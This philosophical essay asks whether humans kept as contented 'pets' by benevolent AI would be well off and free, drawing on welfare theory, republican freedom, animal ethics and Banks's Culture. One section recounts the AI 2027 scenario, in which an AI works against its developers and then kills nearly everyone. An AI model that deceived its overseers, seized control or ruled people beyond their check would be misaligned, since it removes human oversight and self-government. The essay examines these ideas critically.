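The kept humans might know who is in charge and still not be fully informed. A woman might think less of her life if she learned that the keepers had spent twenty generations breeding her family for docility. The keepers could fix this by telling everyone the truth, and anyone who stayed happy would meet the condition of being informed. Autonomy is harder to secure, and it depends on how people became content.

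Petersen thinks the information condition is too strict. He imagines a man who points a gun at you, says he will shoot after counting to ten, and then walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror came from a false belief. On Sumner's theory, we could not say that you were badly off while he counted, although you obviously were. If misery counts when it comes from a mistake, it is hard to see why happiness that comes from conditioning should count for nothing. Sumner mentions a milder view on which such happiness counts for less, so conditioned humans could still be living fairly well.

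Sumner lets people who have all the facts judge for themselves how well their lives are going. If Kagan's businessman discovered the truth, he could conclude that his life had been a farce or that it had been great anyway, and neither answer would be wrong. Bognar argues in *Authentic Happiness* (2010) that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Critics of the keepers may well agree, because on Sumner's view a human who learned everything about the arrangement and freely approved of it would be right about her own life.

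Sumner's conditions also apply only to beings capable of meeting them, so animals and small children live well if they enjoy their lives. Oddly, if the keepers condition a woman who could have formed her own values, her happiness doesn't show that she lives well, but if they breed humans who could never form their own, those humans' happiness counts in full. The theory is probably right about how well the bred humans live, since few people think a dog's pleasure is worthless because the dog can't examine its values. An objection to breeding them must therefore concern something else.

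### Getting used to kindness

Jones (2026) said in a Gresham College lecture that wolves became dogs without being forced. Some lingered near human campfires for warmth and scraps, and over generations they gave up freedom for security. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes how people might do the same with AI. As the systems get better at making decisions, people who insist on choosing for themselves get worse results, so they hand over more decisions and lose the skill of making them. Eventually humanity lives under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't manage her own affairs.

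Adults who live through this change formed their values before the keepers took over. If a woman spent forty years voting, arguing and running a business, and prefers her new life after ten years with the keepers, Sumner's conditions give no reason to discount her opinion. But she might also be like the fox. Elster suggests that sour grapes usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while character planning makes them think more of what they can. It is a good sign if she loves having whole days for music, but less so if she has merely persuaded herself that elections were always pointless.

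If her approval is of the better kind, little has gone wrong for her. Her children have more to complain about, because they never learn to run anything and have no other life to compare with this one. But nobody has tampered with their minds, and most people today also like the kind of society they grew up in.

Krook would not count even the mother's happiness. He compares people who surrender their autonomy to AI with the "happy slaves" of the American South, whose owners defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were content. Krook says that people without freedom can't be truly happy, and he quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony shows that the owners were wrong about how enslaved people felt, which is a good reason to distrust any real keepers who report that their humans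 are content. But it doesn't show that sincere happiness is impossible without freedom, and in the reference case the humans are sincere.

### Conditioning from birth

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government manufactures contented citizens. It grows embryos in bottles and stunts the ones it intends for the lower castes. Nurses let eight-month-old babies crawl towards books and flowers, then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both. Recorded voices tell sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their caste. The director of the hatchery says the aim is "making people like their unescapable social destiny". Citizens take a drug called soma to relieve any unhappiness that remains.

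This case has an identifiable victim. The baby who crawled towards the roses was able to enjoy them, and somebody took that ability away from her. She has lost something even if she never misses it, and her later contentment fails Sumner's autonomy condition because she never had the chance to form her own standards. A strict hedonist would say she has lost only the pleasure that books and roses would have given her, and that the government can make it up to her in other ways.

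Huxley's government conditions lower-caste babies for economic reasons, so that they will consume more and not waste time reading. Benevolent keepers wouldn't need to make babies hate books. They might condition only one attitude, so that children grew up curious, affectionate and well read but never minded being ruled by AI. This would do each child much less harm, since she would lose only a resentment she could never act on. But it would also remove the one complaint that humans might have made about the arrangement. Her approval of the keepers would then count for little, though there would be no reason to doubt her enjoyment of other things, such as playing the cello.

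### Breeding and engineering

Dogs are friendly largely because people wanted friendly dogs. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, from Human Progress, notes that owners have usually put down dogs that attacked people, or at least stopped them from breeding. Breeders who wanted aggressive dogs got those instead. *Are we the wolves now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines AI systems breeding humans in the same way. The systems might encourage people with preferred traits to have children together, introduce genetic changes under the guise of preventing disease, and eventually replace natural reproduction. The post asks whether this would even be bad, since the resulting humans might suffer far less than people do now.

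A woman whom the keepers bred to be placid has no obvious complaint, because without the breeding programme her ancestors would have had different children and she would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. As long as her life is worth living, the programme has not made her worse off. Huxley's baby, by contrast, would have been better off if the nurses had left her alone. Genetic engineering can resemble either case. If the keepers alter one gene in an existing embryo, the same child might have grown up without the change, so she can complain about what they took from her.

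Other people may object to selective breeding, even if it is gentle. The keepers must decide who has children, and those they pass over may lose one of the things they wanted most. People alive today may also object if they have worked to leave descendants who can think for themselves. Some philosophers would say that a world of placid humans is worse than a world of more capable ones, even if it is worse for nobody. Hedonists would disagree, unless the more capable humans would also have enjoyed life more.

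### The creatures in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an extreme case of this shaping. In its "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against its developers. By 2029, Agent-4's successors run most of the economy, and people enjoy high incomes and endless entertainment. In mid-2030, the AI in charge releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

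The AI also engineers human-like creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 acquired in training.

This case differs from the reference case because the AI isn't benevolent and has murdered almost everyone. The murders make the ending appalling however much the creatures enjoy themselves. Normally a person's contentment is both pleasant for her and evidence that her circumstances suit her. The creatures' contentment may be just as pleasant, and a hedonist should count it. But it isn't evidence that their circumstances suit them, because the AI designed them to approve of whatever it did.

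The scenario evidently treats humanity as not having survived. It describes the stored genomes and brain scans as all that remains of an earlier era, and ends by saying that civilisation has a glorious future, "but not with us". Biology alone doesn't prove this right. Dogs can breed with wolves, and many zoologists class them as a subspecies of wolf, so creatures that close to humans might count as human too. But corgis descend from wolves through an unbroken line of animals that raised their own young, whereas the AI made its creatures after killing nearly everyone, and they presumably have no human parents, customs or memories. The AI might one day use the brain scans to bring some people back, but until then those people are not alive in any ordinary sense.

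It is harder to say whether humanity survives if the change is gradual. Suppose benevolent keepers kill nobody and turn humans into the same kind of creature over five hundred generations, with parents raising their own children throughout. Humanity has survived if that only requires an unbroken line of descent, but not if it requires the abilities and culture that people hoped to preserve. In the latter case, nobody could say in which generation humanity ended.

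### What separates keepers from parents?

Defenders of the keepers can reply that everyone's preferences come from somewhere. Evolution made people want company and sugar, and parents and schools shaped many of their other preferences. *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, a comment on LessWrong, points out that no early human was ever the pet of an AI, so evolution could have produced an aversion to being a pet only indirectly, through people's dealings with more powerful humans. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that certain arguments against AI successors would also apply to any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed. Critics therefore need a principle that condemns the way the keepers shape people's preferences without also condemning parenting and schooling.

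They might say that shaping is wrong when it serves the shaper. Breeders have given bulldogs flat faces that appeal to people but make it hard for the dogs to breathe, and Agent-4's creatures exist to gratify an AI. But the keepers in the reference case act for the humans' own sake, so this principle doesn't rule out what they do. It does rule out what many parents do, such as raising a son to take over the farm, and what schools do when they train children to suit employers. Good motives also don't guarantee a good result, since a keeper could sincerely believe that people are better off without curiosity.

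A more promising idea is that people should be able to examine how others shaped them and undo it. A decent upbringing equips children to criticise it, and many grow up to reject their parents' religion or politics. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Keepers could satisfy this condition by shaping how people reflect as well as what they want, so Christman also requires that nothing impaired her reflection. Parents don't fully pass the test, because nobody can choose her first language or start childhood again. But they leave children far more room to change their minds than Huxley's nurses do.

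There is some reason to think the keepers would fail this test. In the reference case every human is content, and the arrangement lasts forever. Even in the best-run countries today, some people resent their government, and among billions of people who were free to reflect, somebody would surely object to being kept. The keepers might win them over with honest arguments, but if nobody objected for ten thousand years, the most likely explanation would be that the keepers had made it very hard to object.

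Consent from earlier generations carries limited weight. If today's adults voted to let the keepers breed their descendants, those who voted in favour could hardly complain, but the descendants would have had no vote. Still, a lack of consent can't be what makes shaping people wrong in general, because children don't consent to school and nobody consented to evolution. Consent matters most when people agree to changes in themselves. If a man misses public life so badly that he asks for a drug to stop minding, he is doing what Elster calls character planning, even if the keepers supply the drug.

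Perhaps the best principle concerns who imposed the limits that people are adapting to. Parents who teach a child to accept death, or her own lack of musical talent, did not create those limits. But the keepers deny people self-government and then remove the wish for it, when they could have granted the wish. Parents sometimes do something similar, as when they ban sweets and praise carrots, but they expect their power over the child to end. The principle also rightly condemns parents who raise a daughter not to want the education they plan to deny her.

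Defenders of the keepers can still say that the keepers withhold self-government for a good reason, such as preventing wars. If so, shaping people not to mind its loss may be a kindness. Whether the shaping is wrong then depends largely on whether the keepers were entitled to withhold self-government.

### People before the change and people after it

Suppose people today learn exactly what their descendants will be like under the keepers, and most are appalled. Their descendants, who know just as much, are glad the change happened. Petersen shows that Sumner's theory has trouble with such conflicts even within one life. A woman might be happy but deceived in her youth, decide in middle age that those years went badly, and decide in old age, when her values have changed, that they went well after all. Both later judgements are informed and autonomous, and Sumner doesn't say which to accept.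 If we always accepted the latest judgement, the keepers could settle any dispute by shaping whoever judged last.

The main reason to side with the earlier people is that the keepers didn't produce their opinion. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful, but an outsider can't tell whether they have discovered something or merely changed. If becoming a vampire makes everyone like being one, their recommendations mean little. People also have to make decisions with the values they have. A loving father has no reason to take a pill that would make him indifferent to his children, even if he knows he would be glad afterwards.

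But the later people know what their lives are like, and outsiders often guess badly. Jason Riis and colleagues found in 2005 that healthy people expected dialysis patients to be much less happy than the patients were. Earlier generations have been wrong about values, too. Many Europeans in 1600 would have been horrified by a society that tolerates atheists, and few people now think their horror counts against it. If people before a change could always veto it, nothing our ancestors would have rejected could count as moral progress.

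How much the later people's approval is worth depends on whether they would have disapproved if the change had been bad. Europeans came to accept religious toleration partly by arguing about it and seeing how it worked, and they could have reached a different conclusion, whereas Agent-4's creatures could not have. People who have simply got used to kind keepers are more like the Europeans, while people bred for docility are more like the creatures. Some philosophers would instead consult an idealised judge who has full information and whom nobody has trained, though it is hard to say what such a judge would want. Even people bred for docility can tell us whether they enjoy their lives, but their approval gives people today almost no reason to let the keepers start breeding humans for docility.

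## Is a kind owner still a master?

Suppose the keepers have never tampered with anyone's preferences, so nobody has reason to doubt that the humans are content. The keepers could still do whatever they liked to them. Some philosophers think this power makes people unfree even if the keepers never use it, and on that view even the kindest owner is a master.

### The slave whose master never interferes

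On one common view, people are free when nobody gets in their way. Isaiah Berlin, who defended this view in a 1958 lecture, compared a person's options to open doors. Anyone who locks one makes you less free, even if you never meant to use it. Otherwise, as Berlin pointed out, a prisoner could set himself free by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, the humans in the reference case don't become free to leave just because none of them wants to.

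A slave whose owner is fond of her and never interferes can travel, marry and speak her mind as she pleases. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that she is less free than she seems, because her owner could stop her whenever he liked and she therefore does all this only with his permission. Philosophers call his account republican because he takes the idea from the Roman republic, where people thought that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave.

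In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other can make. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or threatening to do any of these. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that "arbitrary" means unchecked rather than unreasonable, so a wise ruler's power is arbitrary if nothing makes him use it wisely. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as deciding where to live, what to say and whom to associate with.

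A person can also interfere without dominating. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms. If she made him wait because she had decided it was good for him, she would be dominating him.

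The keepers meet Pettit's definition because they can interfere in anything the humans do, and the humans can't check them. The humans' contentment doesn't change this, because Pettit thinks a constraint reduces freedom even when the person welcomes it. Berlin's followers object only that the exit is locked. Unlocking it would satisfy them even if the keepers could lock it again at will, but it wouldn't satisfy Pettit.

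A milder version of his complaint can be made about some of today's technology. *Digital Domination* draws on republican theory to argue that algorithms give technology executives a power over users and elections that governments struggle to check. Governments may still manage to check it, because executives can be taken to court, whereas in the reference case nobody is left who could take the keepers to court.

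### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. His argument, slightly condensed from the version that Luck sets out, is as follows.

1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. If freedom is worth wanting, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
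5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Someone might reject the fourth premise because a friendly AI would interfere only when it was good for us. Sparrow replies that a dictator who acts only in his subjects' interests is still a dictator, because he decides what their interests are and they cannot resist if they disagree.

The AI might instead ask people what they want and then do it, which is close to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can serve as a tool for human purposes. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to contest its decisions and overthrow it if it won't listen. People could not overthrow a superintelligence clever enough to defeat every attempt to limit its power,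 so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

Sparrow admits that an AI that would never want to act against us pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that if the AI could harm us but never wants to, we are still unfree because we depend on what it wants. If its design made it impossible for it to want to harm us, we might remain free. But he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that something with such a limit would count as an agent. He also fears that an AI with fixed motives might serve a mistaken idea of our interests forever.

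His doubt about agency is the weakest of these points. Luck notes that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Simpson reports that Pettit himself accepted in 2008 that a powerful agent could be checked by something in its own mind that makes it unable to act, as a phobia does. A man too frightened of heights to climb a ladder, for example, has no power over the people on the roof. Ordinary kindness does not disable an owner in this way, because he can still sell his slave even if he chooses not to.

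On Pettit's account, keepers who were incapable of wanting to harm anyone would still dominate people, because they could overrule them for their own good, and he regards paternalism as a clear example of domination. To escape the charge, the keepers would have to be incapable of overruling people at all. But then humans could change the arrangement or leave it whenever they liked, so the AIs would no longer be their keepers.

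### Looking the keepers in the eye

Pettit's informal test for freedom, the "eyeball test", is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail it. They would know that they survived only because the AI allowed it, and would try to please it as dogs and cats try to please us.

It is less clear that the humans in the reference case would fail the test. A slave who is too brave to fear her owner still fails, because the test depends on whether she has good reason to fear him. But these humans seem to have no reason to fear keepers whose kindness is permanent. Real slaves had good reason to flatter even kind owners, because any owner might change his mind, die or go bankrupt. The reference case rules all of that out. Sparrow can still say that the humans are unfree because they depend on someone else's will, but he then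 has to explain why this dependence is so bad when nobody will ever lose anything by it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggests a different explanation of what is wrong with being a kind master's slave. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, unequal power amounts to subordination only if the stronger party uses or endorses the power, or the weaker one submits to it, for example by feeling grateful that the other doesn't use it. Contented humans who regularly thanked the AIs keeping them would fit this description fairly well.

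However, Kolodny thinks that only individual, natural persons can subordinate one another. He mainly meant to exclude collective bodies such as states, but AI systems may not qualify either. If he is right, being kept by a machine might be less degrading than being kept by another human. This is somewhat plausible, since people who would hate to take orders from a neighbour seldom feel humiliated by a traffic light. But a superintelligence that has opinions about how people should live is much more like the neighbour.

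### Should we want God not to exist?

Luck tests the argument by putting God in place of the friendly superintelligence. He borrows a simple conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational impulse would stop it from taking that action.

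Each of Sparrow's reasons seems to apply to God. God's goodness doesn't give people any control over what God does. God might consult them before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disliked the decision. Believers still consider God an agent, even though God cannot want anything immoral. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, not even one who never intervenes.

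Some people do hope that God doesn't exist. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he didn't want there to be a God, and Guy Kahane argued in a 2011 paper that God's existence could make life worse for people who deeply value privacy and independence. Republicans can consistently share this hope.

Believers might say instead that God has a right to rule people, having created them, whereas people would have created the AI. This would be a real difference, but it is irrelevant under Pettit's definition, which concerns whether anyone can check a power, not whether the power is rightful. Someone who excuses God on these grounds has accepted that domination isn't always objectionable, which is all Luck needs to show.

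For readers with no hopes about God either way, Luck offers a civilisation of aliens advanced enough to interfere in our lives at will, but so good that they would do so only when it was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such aliens existed. Their case is closer to the reference case than God's is, and it is hard to feel oppressed by them, perhaps because we imagine them far away and leaving us alone. In 2003, Matthew Kramer described a similar case, in which a gentle giant could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer thought that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. The keepers differ from the giant in that they run the world their humans live in.

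### A guardian or an owner?

Luck responds by rejecting, or at least weakening, the first premise. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself. In both, people become decadent and frightened, and plan to attack every alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, a superintelligence. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI prevents the attack.

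The second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates people and the first one does not. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. An ideal guardian would leave people as free as it could while remaining able to stop them when that was right. It would let a parent scold a child too harshly, because intervening would take away more freedom than was justified, but it would stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

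His example does not show that a superior being may take charge of people for their own good, as keepers do. The AI in the second future acts to protect the aliens, and almost everyone agrees that force is sometimes justified to stop people from harming others. Even a committed republican could prefer that future, since the first one ends with humanity dominating the galaxy.

Parents provide a better precedent. Luck cites *Child-rearing with Minimal Domination* (2021), in which the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children, because no society could remove every opportunity to misuse parental power without sacrificing children's more important interest in adequate care and intimacy. She still thinks society should adopt the child-rearing arrangement that involves the least domination.

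A superintelligence wouldn't gain a parent's authority over humans just by being cleverer than them. Luck mentions the comparison of humans to children in a footnote but rightly doesn't argue from it. Adults have authority over young children because young children can't yet manage their own lives, and a brilliant mathematician has no right to manage the lives of her less clever neighbours. Pettit similarly reserves the status of a free person for adult, "able-minded" members of society, and people don't lose that status because someone else is more able.

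Luck is therefore defending a guardian, and probably not a keeper. His guardian could hold just as much power as a keeper, so his view is compatible with the first condition of the reference case. But a guardian who wanted people to be as free as possible would let them govern themselves, and would let those who disliked the arrangement leave unless leaving would lead to something terrible. In the reference case, humans can never change the arrangement or leave it, whatever their reasons, which is hard to describe as being "as free as possible". Luck says his claim is only that the loss of freedom would not be what made a friendly superintelligence bad, provided the right kind of agent were responsible. He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good.

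If such a guardian is possible, Minsky was wrong that life as pets is the best we can hope for. That weakens Luck's comparison with boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking, because the best future with AI would be better than the one Sparrow condemns.

Republicans have some difficulty explaining why the guardian is so much better than the keeper. Both could interfere in every choice anyone makes, and nobody could check either, so both dominate people completely. Pettit allows that interference matters when two regimes are equally dominating, which would favour the guardian. But most people would ask first whether they could run their own town or move abroad, not just use the answer to break a tie. So it seems a good account of freedom must give considerable weight to what the powerful actually do, as well as what they could do.

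### Do the neighbours dominate you too?

Critics have long suspected that if an unused power can make people unfree, then nobody has ever been free. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, makes this objection to a theory related to Pettit's, arguing that everyone is unfree if even a very improbable constraint counts.

Simpson develops the objection against Pettit with a story about three masters and a slave. No master alone is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. All three are kind, so nobody interferes. But the slave does what he wants only because they jointly let him, and he would be sensible to stay on good terms with them. If that makes him unfree, everybody else is unfree too, because a few neighbours could always gang up on any one person.

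The usual answer is that the state protects people from their neighbours, while the people as a whole can resist a tyrannical state. But people who can act together to overthrow a government can also crush any individual. Simpson argues that everyone is therefore at the mercy of the people if this shared power is real, and of the state if it isn't. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's decency, and that a power may be harmless if whoever holds it has enough self-control.

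Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a crowd of people who might join forces doesn't yet have the ability to interfere. They imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening, past the homes of two people who would each like to attack her but could only do it together. The two can't act unless each knows what the other wants and they can agree on a time and place, and in a healthy society asking around is risky. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help. They already have the ability to interfere, so they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee.

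In a working democracy, people similarly know that many others would join them in resisting a coup, but they don't expect the same support for attacking a randomly chosen individual. The people can therefore restrain the state without dominating each citizen. Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

Lovett and Pettit's distinction works well for strangers in the park, but less well for the three masters, who could easily come to an agreement. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have good reason to fear the masters, but say the masters don't dominate him until they are in a position to act. It is odd for a theory of freedom to make domination depend on whether the masters have already agreed.

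None of this would clear the keepers of domination. They already run everything and could interfere with anyone immediately, without first finding one another or making a plan. Sparrow's argument therefore survives even if Lovett and Pettit are right that ordinary neighbours don't dominate each other.

Simpson's own conclusion, that we can be free while trusting our neighbours to behave, is more useful to the keepers' defenders. They may ask why we couldn't also be free while trusting keepers who are far more reliable than any neighbour. One answer is that neighbours depend equally on each other's decency. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting with others, so even kings have to care what people think of them. The kept humans have no such hold over their keepers, so they must completely trust keepers who have no need to trust them.

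### What real pets show

Defenders of a future in which humans are AI's pets often point to happy dogs, and critics point to the indignity of a collar. Some of the wrongs in actual pet-keeping would not occur under benevolent keepers. For example, the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals has estimated that shelters in the United States kill about 920,000 animals a year, many of them unwanted pets. A more useful question is whether keeping a pet would still be wrong if every owner were kind.

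In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), the legal scholar Gary Francione and Anna Charlton argue that every animal has a right not to be property, and that a pet is property however much its owner loves it. They also object to the dependence that domestication creates. Pets rely on people for food, company and exercise, and unlike children they never outgrow this, because people bred them to be dependent. Francione and Charlton live with rescued dogs and think people should look after the pets that already exist, but they want people to stop breeding more, even if that means the end of dogs.

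Francione and Charlton's objection to permanent dependence applies fully to the reference case, whether or not the keepers legally own anyone. Their remedy for dogs is to stop breeding them, because most dogs could not live decently on their own. This remedy suits humans badly. If humans stopped having children, humanity would die out, and few of Sparrow's readers would regard that as a victory for freedom. Adult humans have governed themselves for thousands of years, so the obvious remedy is to release them.

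Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject the idea that dependence is undignified. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they point out that everybody depends on others, some much more than most, and that we don't think people with severe intellectual disabilities would be better off never having been born. They propose that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in. Dogs can't vote, but they can show what they like and dislike, and humans who know them well can represent them when a community makes its rules. As citizens, domesticated animals would have claims to medical care, protection and the use of public spaces, and people could no longer treat them as possessions.

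Keepers could adopt this model for humans, who would make much better citizens than dogs because they can speak for themselves. A human who helped to write the rules of her city would have a higher status than one whose keepers merely noticed when she seemed unhappy. Pettit would reply that she still had a say only because her keepers allowed it. He would be right, but the same is true of the dogs in *Zoopolis*, who could never enforce their rights against people. If citizenship would be worth having for a dog, then someone's status can improve a great deal while another party keeps all the power.

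Alasdair Cochrane goes further in defending keeping animals. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), he argues that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty. They do have strong interests in not suffering and in continuing to live. Confinement is wrong when it frustrates those interests, as it does for a parrot that plucks out its feathers in a small cage. But a dog with plenty of exercise and company loses nothing by having an owner, because it doesn't decide how it wants to live and then try to live that way. Cochrane allows that great apes and cetaceans, such as whales and dolphins, may be exceptions.

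Most adult humans can form plans and ideals, revise them after reflection, and organise their lives around them, which Cochrane thinks dogs cannot do. When somebody forces a woman to abandon her religion or her career, she loses something even if her new life is just as pleasant, because it is no longer the life she was trying to lead. So Cochrane's defence of kind dog owners does not support kind owners of people unless those people lack this capacity, as very young children do, or as adults might if keepers had bred it out of them.

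His argument doesn't prove Sparrow right, though. It shows that adults have an interest in pursuing their own aims without interference, but kind keepers might let them pursue most of those aims. The reference case frustrates anyone who wants to live under a government of their own, but not necessarily the nun or the cellist. To show that the keepers wrong these women too, a critic still needs Pettit's claim that even unused power takes away freedom.

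The happiness of real pets is weak evidence for either side, because dogs, which people bred to be tame, probably don't want the kind of liberty in dispute.

### Mothers instead of owners

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a different relationship, that of a mother and her baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive. He said they should instead try to give it something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about them even once it was more powerful than they were. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI.

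The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to aim for collaboration between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had long proposed something similar, in which engineers would build fixed objectives into AI systems much as evolution built instincts into animals. But unlike a mother with her baby, LeCun's AI would have to submit to humans, since submission and empathy were the two most important objectives on his list.

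A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. She comes when it cries, partly because evolution has made the sound very hard for her to ignore. If an AI's maternal instinct were so strong that it couldn't ignore people at all, the instinct would resemble the phobia that Pettit accepts as a genuine check. But Hinton expected most caring AI systems to keep their maternal instincts because they would not want people to die. They would then be like the AI Sparrow describes, which could turn against us but never wants to, so Sparrow would say that the people in their care were unfree.

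A mother also meets her baby's needs without letting it make the decisions. If she comes running when her two-year-old screams, she will still take the scissors away. People living under a maternal AI could expect food, comfort and rescue whenever they needed them, but could not expect to win an argument with it about how they should live.

Being a child is normally better than being a pet, mainly because childhood ends. Good parents teach their children to manage without them, then give up their power over them. Until then, teachers, courts and relatives can step in if the parents abuse that power. In the reference case nobody can step in, and the humans never come of age, however capable they become. Calling the keepers mothers might imply that they love the humans, but the reference case already assumes that they are benevolent. To give people a child's status rather than a pet's, the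 keepers would have to prepare them to run their own affairs and then let them do it.

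## Would human lives still have a point if nothing depended on them?

Even if the keepers loved their humans, left them alone and never tampered with their minds, some people would still find this future depressing because nothing important would depend on what humans did. The world would run just as well if every human spent a year in bed, since the keepers would cure diseases, prevent wars and explore the galaxy.

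The best-known picture of such a life is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Some thirty trillion people live in it, mostly on huge artificial worlds in space. They stay healthy for three or four centuries, have glands that release any drug they want, and never need money or a job. AIs called Minds, vastly cleverer than any person, run the artificial worlds and the starships.

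### Passengers, pets and parasites

When CNN asked Banks in 2008 whether he would like to live in the Culture, he said he absolutely would and called it "my secular heaven" (quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?*, 2008). In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), he said his stories probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much.

In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that the Culture's starships don't need the people aboard, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He thought people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's humans would find life slightly empty if they only enjoyed themselves. Their remedy is Contact, an organisation that seeks out less advanced civilisations and meddles in their history, openly or secretly, to improve them. Most citizens never work for Contact and rarely see its ships,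 so its good deeds make them feel useful only indirectly.

Alan Jacobs notes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that in Banks's Culture novels, the Mind in charge of a ship or artificial world monitors the inhabitants to make sure they are content. The Minds also designed the Culture's language to influence how its speakers think.

Still, the Culture is a gentler place than the reference case. Any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result would affect can take part. Anyone can leave, though they lose the technology and Contact watches where they go. It is less clear that the votes would count for much if the Minds disagreed. Banks says that on board ship even the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to see a supernova. But people are free to leave, so if something is missing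 from their lives, captivity can't be the reason.

Banks didn't think such lives would be missing much. He said in *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011) that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do", which is roughly what many owners say about their dogs. He thought machines could do everything better than humans except be human and, arguably, have fun, so humans should concentrate on those and stop competing.

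Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, disagrees so strongly that he fights for the Culture's enemies, the Idirans, a species of religious conquerors. On the surface, he objects that the Culture's people have surrendered their humanity to machines. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, thinks his real objection is that the Culture turns everything into a joke, whereas the Idirans' actions have meaning. The Idirans get that meaning from a holy war, which makes it less appealing, but a person could agree with Horza about the Culture without wanting to join the Idirans.

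### The trouble with Aslan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligent AI safe, put the objection more carefully. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the great lion Aslan fight the White Witch. But Aslan is the one who defeats her, and he had gathered an army before the children arrived and could have won without them. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds make the people of the Culture unnecessary in the same way.

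He has smaller complaints as well. The Culture's games are very complicated, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. If you want something, you ask a Mind, and it helps you instead of telling you to work it out yourself. People don't become any wiser or stronger over their four-century lives.

His main complaint would remain if all of that were put right. He asks readers to imagine a world with the same wealth, health, freedom and opportunity but no Minds to take over the role of main character, and to say which world they would prefer. He thinks that people living among the Minds are no longer the ones whose efforts decide how things turn out. He doesn't think the mere existence of cleverer beings has this effect. He believes the universe is large enough to already contain minds far more impressive than his, and they don't bother him because they are not involved in human affairs.

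Yudkowsky argues that the Minds would make people unnecessary even if they never meddled. He imagines a reader objecting that the trouble is how the Minds manipulate people and use them as pawns, and that a better society would forbid big minds to interfere with small ones without consent. Such a law would stop a Mind from tricking you into a dangerous mission, but a Mind could still do in a moment whatever you had spent your life on, and you would know it. Aslan, too, makes the children unnecessary just by being there, without bullying or deceiving them.

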